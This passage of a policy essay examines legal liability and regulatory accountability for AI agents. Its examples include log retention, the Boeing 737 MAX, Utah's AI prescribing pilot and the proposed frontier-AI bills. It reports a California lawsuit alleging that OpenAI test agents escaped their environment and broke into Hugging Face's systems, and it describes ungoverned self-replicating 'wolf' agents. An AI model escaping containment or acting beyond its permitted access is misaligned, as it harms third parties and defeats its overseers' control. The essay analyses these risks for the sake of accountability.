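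| What the records show | Likely result | Who probably has them |
|---|---|---|
| The screen stated that the bank details had changed | The clerk was careless, and the firm pays | The firm or the developer, if either saved what the screen displayed |
| The clerk had half an hour for 200 requests | The firm was careless, and pays | The firm |
| Other customers had warned the developer about this fraud | The firm may recover some of its loss from the developer | The developer |
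| The client had vouched for the new bank details | The client bears part of the loss | The client and the firm |

Jankov and Piernot (2026) point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but they may not log which version of the model ran, what instructions and documents it received, or which thresholds applied. A system that passed its tests in spring may behave differently by autumn, and without a record of the changes nobody can establish which version was used for the decision.

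The AI Act requires developers and operators of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but only if the logs are "under their control". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out the developer's duty, and the operator's is almost identical. If a cloud company holds the logs and neither party has arranged access to them, each can truthfully deny controlling them.

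Six months is also short compared with the three years that the product liability directive gives an injured person to sue after discovering the damage, the defect and who is liable. An operator could keep its logs for seven months, delete them lawfully and receive a claim the following year. Courts can order a defendant to disclose only evidence it still has. The Act calls for longer storage where the system's purpose makes that appropriate, but there was a reason not to require ten years for all logs, since they contain personal data, which privacy law discourages companies from keeping longer than necessary.

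Logs of the agent's actions may contain little about the people around it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns companies that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. They need to record who the reviewer was, what they had authority to decide, what should have made them intervene, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. For an approval, the most useful record may be a copy of what the reviewer saw. A clerk who saw only a name and an amount could use it in their defence, and it would be evidence against a clerk who ignored a warning.

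Courts in the United States can order broad disclosure before a trial. One court considered the pressure on staff as well as the software when it ordered UnitedHealth to produce its appraisal and discipline records. Companies must also preserve relevant records once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a company loses electronic records it should have kept, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A firm that never logged its approval screens doesn't face this penalty, because it has no such records to preserve. The EU's presumptions handle missing evidence better, since a claimant who would have excessive difficulty proving a defect may succeed by showing that one was likely.

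### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of the agents, so the case depends largely on what it could have foreseen.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and attributes it to OpenAI's decisions, dismissing talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards that its public products have, and used a flawed environment without proper oversight to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents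 had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit singles the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the allegations.

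OpenAI's argument could help it show that it took as much care as its competitors, but the tug company's case shows that an entire industry can take too little care. If every major lab has identified the problem, it also becomes harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If OpenAI knew of dozens of these incidents before July, an escape was plainly foreseeable, and the remaining question is whether its precautions were reasonable. Incidents that happened or came to light after that can show that the danger continues, but not what the company should have known in July. The alleged warning signs in the weeks before the attack are better evidence, if the state can prove that somebody saw them or should have.

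California is suing OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, rather than for negligence (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Public nuisance covers conduct that endangers the community at large. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to make changes, return money that people and organisations lost, give up profits from the challenged practices, and pay penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Such a suit can make a company more careful even when the individual victims are unknown or have lost little, but it is a poor substitute for a damages claim when a victim has suffered a large loss.

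AB 316 may not bar the autonomy defence here, because it applies when AI has allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and California is suing to protect the public. A court might still reject the defence on ordinary principles, since OpenAI chose to run the tests.

The two sides are also fighting over records. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a formal demand for evidence at the end of September. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If a state with subpoena powers struggles to find out what happened, a small company whose server an agent has damaged will struggle far more.

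### Strict liability, negligence or the law of dogs

Lawyers disagree about which rule should govern harm from AI agents. A rule can make some people more careful and still leave others without compensation, so any comparison of the rules has to consider both effects.

Negligence law encourages developers and operators to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, but gives them little reason to consider whether to use the agent at all. Suppose an agent saves the accounting firm $150,000 a year but causes other people $200,000 of losses, even with every reasonable precaution. Because the firm was careful, it pays nothing and keeps the agent, although the agent does more harm than good. The people who lost the $200,000 get no compensation, and neither do people who can't prove carelessness because the records no longer exist.

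Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay the $200,000 and would probably stop using the agent or use it less. Victims would not have to prove what a reasonable developer does, which suits a technology with few settled practices. But if strict liability applied only to AI, a firm might go back to human clerks who cause more losses, because it wouldn't have to pay for the clerks' blameless mistakes.

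The choice of whom to make strictly liable also matters, because developers can fix a flaw for every customer at once, but operators choose the thresholds, the workload and the permissions. If developers alone had to pay, an operator could send its clerk 200 requests a day at little cost to itself. Developers would need to recover some of the money from careless operators through contracts or the courts. Strict liability also leaves losses uncompensated when the company can't pay or the law excludes that type of loss, as the EU directive does with the restaurant owner's $40,000.

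Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, have proposed a third approach based on medieval English law about animals. They sort AI systems by how much risk each one poses and whether anyone can be held accountable for it (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody clearly is |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | "Pomeranians", such as a city's advice chatbot: the owner corrects mistakes and compensates people | "Foxes", such as an open-source model that thousands of people have modified: society mostly tolerates them |
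| High risk | "Pit bulls", such as a system that ranks emergency patients: closer regulation, with the owner liable | "Wolves", such as agents that earn money and create more agents without oversight: existing law may reach nobody |

This approach makes identifiable owners careful, especially those with dangerous systems. But people harmed by a fox or a wolf may get no compensation unless the creator released a malicious model or was extremely careless. That could tempt a developer to release a risky model and disown it, to avoid the liability that comes with keeping control. Some cases are also hard to classify. Farrar describes the Hugging Face attack as one version of the wolf scenario, but the agents were closer to a dangerous dog that had escaped its owner, since OpenAI created them, was running them and is now a defendant.

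Under traditional common law, the keeper of a wild animal was strictly liable for the harm it did, while a dog's owner was strictly liable only after learning that the dog was dangerous. Applied to AI, the rule for dogs would make a developer strictly liable only after it learned of a first serious incident, which would give it a reason not to look for one. California dropped the knowledge requirement for dog bites, so owners are liable even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. A similar rule for high-risk AI agents would remove the developer's reason to avoid learning about incidents.

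Liability rules cannot compensate victims when the company responsible is bankrupt or cannot be found. For defective products, the EU directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for such victims, "preferably not funded by public revenue". One alternative to public funding is a levy on the developers and operators of high-risk agents. This would make careful companies pay for harm done by careless ones, but the victims would be compensated.

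## What regulators answer for

A regulator may have helped to cause the harm by approving the product, or by excusing the company from a rule that would have stopped it. The liability rules for developers and operators don't cover regulators, and victims can rarely make the regulator pay.

### How a regulator becomes part of the cause

Suppose a state board oversees accounting firms, including the AI agents they use to pay bills, and one of these agents sends clients' money to criminals. The board could have contributed to the loss in several ways.

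| What the board did | What it could have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the agent | How the agent handles forged invoices | Planted some and counted how many it paid |
| Exempted the firm from a rule | Whom the rule protects, and from what | Limited the exemption to a few clients and a few months |
| Let the developer do the checking | Who pays the checkers, and how often they find faults | Repeated a random sample of the checks |
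| Set a weak standard | Which past frauds would have met the standard | Tightened it before firms came to rely on it |
| Ignored warnings | What was in its own complaints file | Suspended the agent, or ordered a repair by a fixed date |

Approvals and exemptions are the easiest regulatory decisions to trace, because the firm could not lawfully have used the agent without them. A regulator that grants an exemption also has little excuse for not knowing about the agent, since someone had to explain which rule prevented its use. Arizona, for example, had excused companies like Uber from its paperwork as long as a safety driver was in the car. Ignoring a warning can be just as much a cause of harm, as it was for the office manager who knew about the faulty deletions, but it is harder to trace because it leaves no signed document.

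Under Baum and Laux's test, the board is an approver if the agent needs its permission to run. Otherwise, the board is a monitor and can allow harm by doing nothing.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

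Both crashes involved MCAS, an automatic function that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to lift the nose in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by moving part of the tail to push the nose down. It used only one of the plane's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept forcing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

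The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify Boeing's 737 MAX before US airlines could fly it. The agency has long let manufacturers' employees do part of this work on its behalf, because it can't hire enough specialists. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general. An FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500.

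Boeing had presented MCAS as a small change to an existing system and said it would seldom operate. In 2016 the company changed MCAS so that it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and at low speeds as well as high ones. The inspector general found that some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this, but that key certification engineers didn't, and neither did the officials who decided how much training pilots needed.

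In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Investigators for the House of Representatives found that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew of this test and did not report it.

The FAA was only partly at fault when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, because Boeing had not told it everything about the plane. But the agency could still have required a new review of any change to a flight control, or asked ordinary pilots to fly a simulator with a failed sensor.

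The FAA's position was worse after the Lion Air crash. It told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December 2018 its own analysts estimated that, without a repair, the MAX fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its life. They based this on about 4,800 planes flying for 45 years. Only about 350 were flying that winter, so the same rate implied roughly a 1% chance of another crash in the following four months. The plane's record suggested a far higher risk, because it had already crashed once in its first 17 months of service, with an even smaller fleet. The 1% figure might have made waiting for the software seem tolerable. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and many other countries had.

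The official inquiries blamed both Boeing and the FAA. The House transportation committee's report of September 2020 described faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, concealment by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had never assessed MCAS as a complete function. A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary, however, considered the certification process effective and advised the FAA to keep delegating. Indonesian investigators also found fault with a repair shop that had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor, and with the airline's maintenance and crew.

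Boeing bore almost all of the penalties. In January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA about MCAS. This included a criminal fine of $243.6 million and $500 million for the victims' families, and most of the rest went to airlines. The company also paid $200 million over misleading statements to investors, and its former chief executive paid $1 million. Prosecutors later accused Boeing of breaking the 2021 agreement, then made a new one worth about $1.1 billion, and a judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. The only individual prosecuted, a Boeing technical pilot, was acquitted.

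The FAA paid no penalty, and no FAA official faced charges. Congress passed a law in December 2020 that gave the agency more control over the Boeing employees who act on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS.

Boeing deserves most of the blame for the first crash because it had the test results and withheld them. The FAA deserves a much larger share of the blame for the second, because by then it knew what MCAS could do and it alone could have grounded every American MAX with one order.

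### Why regulators seldom pay

Governments generally can't be sued without their consent, and that consent usually has exceptions. In the United States, people can sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement. The Supreme Court applied this exception to aircraft certification in 1984. A Boeing 707 had caught fire near Paris, killing more than 120 people, and the claimants argued that US inspectors should never have certified it. The Court held that regulators had made a policy choice to spot-check manufacturers instead of inspecting everything, and that nobody could sue over that choice or its results. The FAA's handling of the MAX was very close to the conduct this decision protects.

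The immunity has limits. Four years later, the Court allowed a claim for a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine. His parents alleged that officials had licensed it without receiving test data that the law required. The officials had no right to skip that step, so no policy judgement was involved. A regulator is therefore easier to sue when its rules are firm, which gives whoever drafts them a perverse incentive to keep them vague.

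Even when a regulator has no immunity, a victim has to show that it owed a duty to people like them. Judges often find no such duty because a regulator serves the public as a whole. In 1987, for example, Britain's Privy Council rejected a claim by depositors who had lost their savings in a Hong Kong company that the local regulator had registered. Courts are more willing to find a duty when someone is physically injured after relying on a particular inspection. In 1998, England's Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had passed a home-built aeroplane as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger injured in it.

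Any remaining claims can still fail on causation. Suppose a careful review would have caught 40% of the dangerous products that a careless regulator let through, and 100 of those products each injure one person. The carelessness caused about 40 of the injuries. But each victim normally has to show that a careful review would probably have prevented their own injury, and a 40% chance is too low to show that, so the regulator pays nothing.

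Courts sometimes hold regulators liable for failing to act. French doctors prescribed Mediator, a diabetes drug that many patients took to lose weight, until 2009, although evidence that it damaged heart valves had been building up for a decade. France's highest administrative court held the state liable for failing to suspend the drug from 1999. In 2021 a criminal court convicted the manufacturer, Servier, and fined the national medicines agency €303,000 for negligence. But taxpayers fund the agency, so they bear the cost of the fine, and the officials who ignored the warnings may have retired.

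### Courts, inquiries, auditors and voters

Judicial review lets a court cancel a regulator's decision that was unlawful or unreasonable. It rarely brings compensation, and it works better against decisions than against inaction. US courts presume that they can't review an agency's refusal to enforce its rules, so an airline could have challenged an order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX more easily than a passenger could have challenged the lack of one.

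Public inquiries such as Robodebt's Royal Commission can examine inaction by questioning officials under oath and publishing what each of them knew, but they usually start after the damage is done. Auditors can start sooner. In October 2015, three years before the Lion Air crash, the transportation department's inspector general reported that the FAA had no effective way to determine how many staff it needed to oversee delegated work or where the risks were greatest. But auditors can only make recommendations, which others have to act on.

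Voters can remove the politicians in charge, but few people vote for a president based on his views on aircraft certification, and responsibility is easily blurred. Congress passed a law pressing the FAA to delegate more three weeks before the Lion Air crash, and one of its own House committees later condemned the agency's oversight.

These routes are slow and compensate almost nobody, which is an argument for letting victims sue regulators. The usual objection is that regulators would become too cautious. Suppose an AI that reads scans would save 50 lives a year and cause five deaths through its mistakes. Delaying it for a year would then lead to 45 more deaths. But an official who approved it could face five lawsuits, while one who delayed it would face none, because nobody can identify the patients it would have saved. Regulators already have reason to fear publicized harm, and lawsuits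 would add to that fear.

The objection is weaker where regulators are under pressure to approve. The FAA was overseeing a national manufacturer in a hurry to compete with Airbus, and it gave approval too easily. A reasonable compromise would follow the polio case and make regulators liable for skipping a required step or failing to act on a specific warning, but not for weighing risks and benefits badly. That would not discourage officials who do the required work from granting approvals. For this to work, the rules would have to include some firm requirements for regulators.

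### Utah's 501st patient

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state added two health pilots alongside it, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor therapy.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician oversight for Nolla's AI. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews each decision after the AI has made it. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, which limits the harm it can do.

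Some acne creams are unsafe in pregnancy. Suppose the AI misreads a patient's answer to a question about pregnancy and prescribes her one of these creams. If she is the 50th patient, the physician who signed is partly answerable. If she is the 300th, a physician might catch the mistake in time to warn her. If she is the 501st, a physician may never look at her case. If 200 patients use the service each week and a physician samples 20 of them, the chance that anyone looks at hers is one in ten.

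The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a 12-month contract, makes the company, Nolla, "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. It gives patients better protection than most software customers get. Nolla's terms of use, which the state reviews before launch, may not limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Patients who suffer physical harm can still sue under any law that the agreement doesn't waive.

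The state takes on much less. By its own terms, the agreement is "regulatory mitigation only" and not an endorsement or approval of Nolla's AI. That wording may help the state in court, and Utah's immunity law generally protects it from claims over the licences and authorisations it issues and over careless inspections. But the AI could not lawfully have prescribed anything without the exemption, so by the but-for test Utah's decision is a cause of whatever follows.

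Officials should therefore have to answer for the stages in some other way, starting with the number of patients reviewed. If physicians find no harmful prescription among the first 500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A fault that harms one patient in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of not appearing among those 500. Five hundred is a sensible number for catching common mistakes, but it is too small for rare ones, which the weekly sample would also be slow to find.

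The officials who agreed to the stages should be able to say what result would have kept the AI at 100 patients, and what would send it back from the weekly sample to full review. They should also know how often the physicians disagreed with the AI, because the early stages are weaker evidence than they seem if approval fatigue had set in by the hundredth prescription. If the officials have good answers, they reasonably accepted the risk of the 501st patient's injury on her behalf, and the company should compensate her. If they picked round numbers and never looked at the results, they share the blame for her injury.

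### Who could stop a model

Nolla had to wait for Utah's approval. Most federal proposals in 2026 would let a developer release a model unless somebody stops it, which makes the government a monitor. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal came closer to certification because it would have required developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing before putting them on the market (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

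The main bill now before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no progress since the bill went to two House committees, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident such as an unsupervised cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. A provisional order would take effect at once and last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify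 the order, but courts ordinarily could not lift it at that stage. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding.

Anthropic circulated a different draft in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. It uses similar figures for deaths and damage, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

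Six weeks later, by contrast, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and a government power to slow development. The government could block a release, or training inside a company, that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public", even if the danger was not imminent. It would follow a set administrative procedure.

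| | FRONTIER Act | Leaked Anthropic draft | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stops a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | The government, after an administrative process |
| What they must find | An imminent catastrophe | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophe | An unacceptable risk to the public |
| Who checks the model | Verifiers with a federal licence | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies or licensed testers, plus evaluators inside the company |
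| What a careless checker risks | Its licence | No licence to lose | Not specified |

The word "imminent" causes the same problem here as in OpenAI's rule for calling the police. By the time anyone sees that the danger is imminent, the model may have escaped or been released to the public, and may be impossible to recall. Amodei's wording avoids this problem but leaves officials to decide what is unacceptable, and a company would struggle to predict their decision.

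The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Officials could raise that figure by regulation but not lower it. As developers learn to train capable models with less computing, a dangerous model could fall outside the law.

### Who would answer for letting it through

The FRONTIER Act would give much of the checking to private verifiers. Each of the largest developers would have to hire one, which would report at least every six months and tell the Secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The verifier would judge whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company chosen by the developer would therefore make a value judgement about other people's safety, though officials would have approved its method.

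If a verifier passed a model that later caused deaths, people could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would need unusually strong proof. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, because a single claim could bankrupt them. But near-total immunity is more protection than they need. A cap on damages would limit the risk while still leaving verifiers with something to lose. Courts elsewhere have held private certifiers to account. In 2021, a French appeal court found the German company TÜV Rheinland negligent for its certification of a manufacturer that had filled breast implants with industrial silicone.

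A verifier could lose its licence if the models it passed turned out to be unsafe, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This exception is fair to a verifier whose client ignored its advice, but it also gives every verifier a reason to list dozens of possible faults in each report. Officials might then overlook the serious one.

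The Secretary would have to notify Congress of each emergency order within three days and publish the final orders. The Secretary would also report twice a year on the orders issued, renewed and withdrawn, but the bill doesn't require that report to include warnings from verifiers that led to no order. Victims would also have little prospect of suing over a failure to act on a warning, since deciding whether a risk is imminent takes the kind of judgement that the 1984 ruling protects.

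Developers could still be sued, because the bill leaves generally applicable state laws in place. Amodei goes further and says obeying the new rules should not shield a company from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but adds that liability isn't enough on its own. Liability may matter more to victims than who holds the power to block, since the developer is most likely to be able to pay them.

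### The critics

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought even the FRONTIER Act too weak when its sponsors circulated a draft in June. They were much angrier about Anthropic's draft. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the judge would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of failing to block it. The draft would also stop states from suspending a model over catastrophic risks, so he thinks it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

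Calvin's point about the judge is hard to answer, because requiring a judge's approval first would build into the law the opposite of the error that critics of cautious regulators complain about. The case for involving a court at some stage is stronger. As the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests, a Secretary who could suspend a model without a judge might use the power against a company that had annoyed the president. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and has the courts review the decision later, which seems the better order when a mistaken suspension costs a company some weeks of revenue and a mistaken release could kill people. Anthropic called its draft "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), but promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

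Amodei's plan has drawn objections from both directions. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports giving the government power to block models, despite expecting "many huge problems" with it, but also wants a pause in AI research and an international agreement. Amodei would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one, which Lifland estimates would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. On the other side, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

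Advocates of lighter regulation object most to letting states go further than Congress. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law must replace state rules because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing. A single rule is certainly cheaper to follow. But a state with its own powers might catch a danger that the federal regulator misses, and a law that removes those powers leaves one office responsible for every model in the country.

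Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Any bill would still have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation, as *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out. Whenever an evaluator warns of an imminent catastrophe and the government decides not to act, a named official should have to send Congress written reasons within days. This amendment would add little burden under any of these plans. The FAA's analysts had written down their estimate of 15 crashes by December 2018, but Congress did not publish it until a year later, nine months after the second crash.
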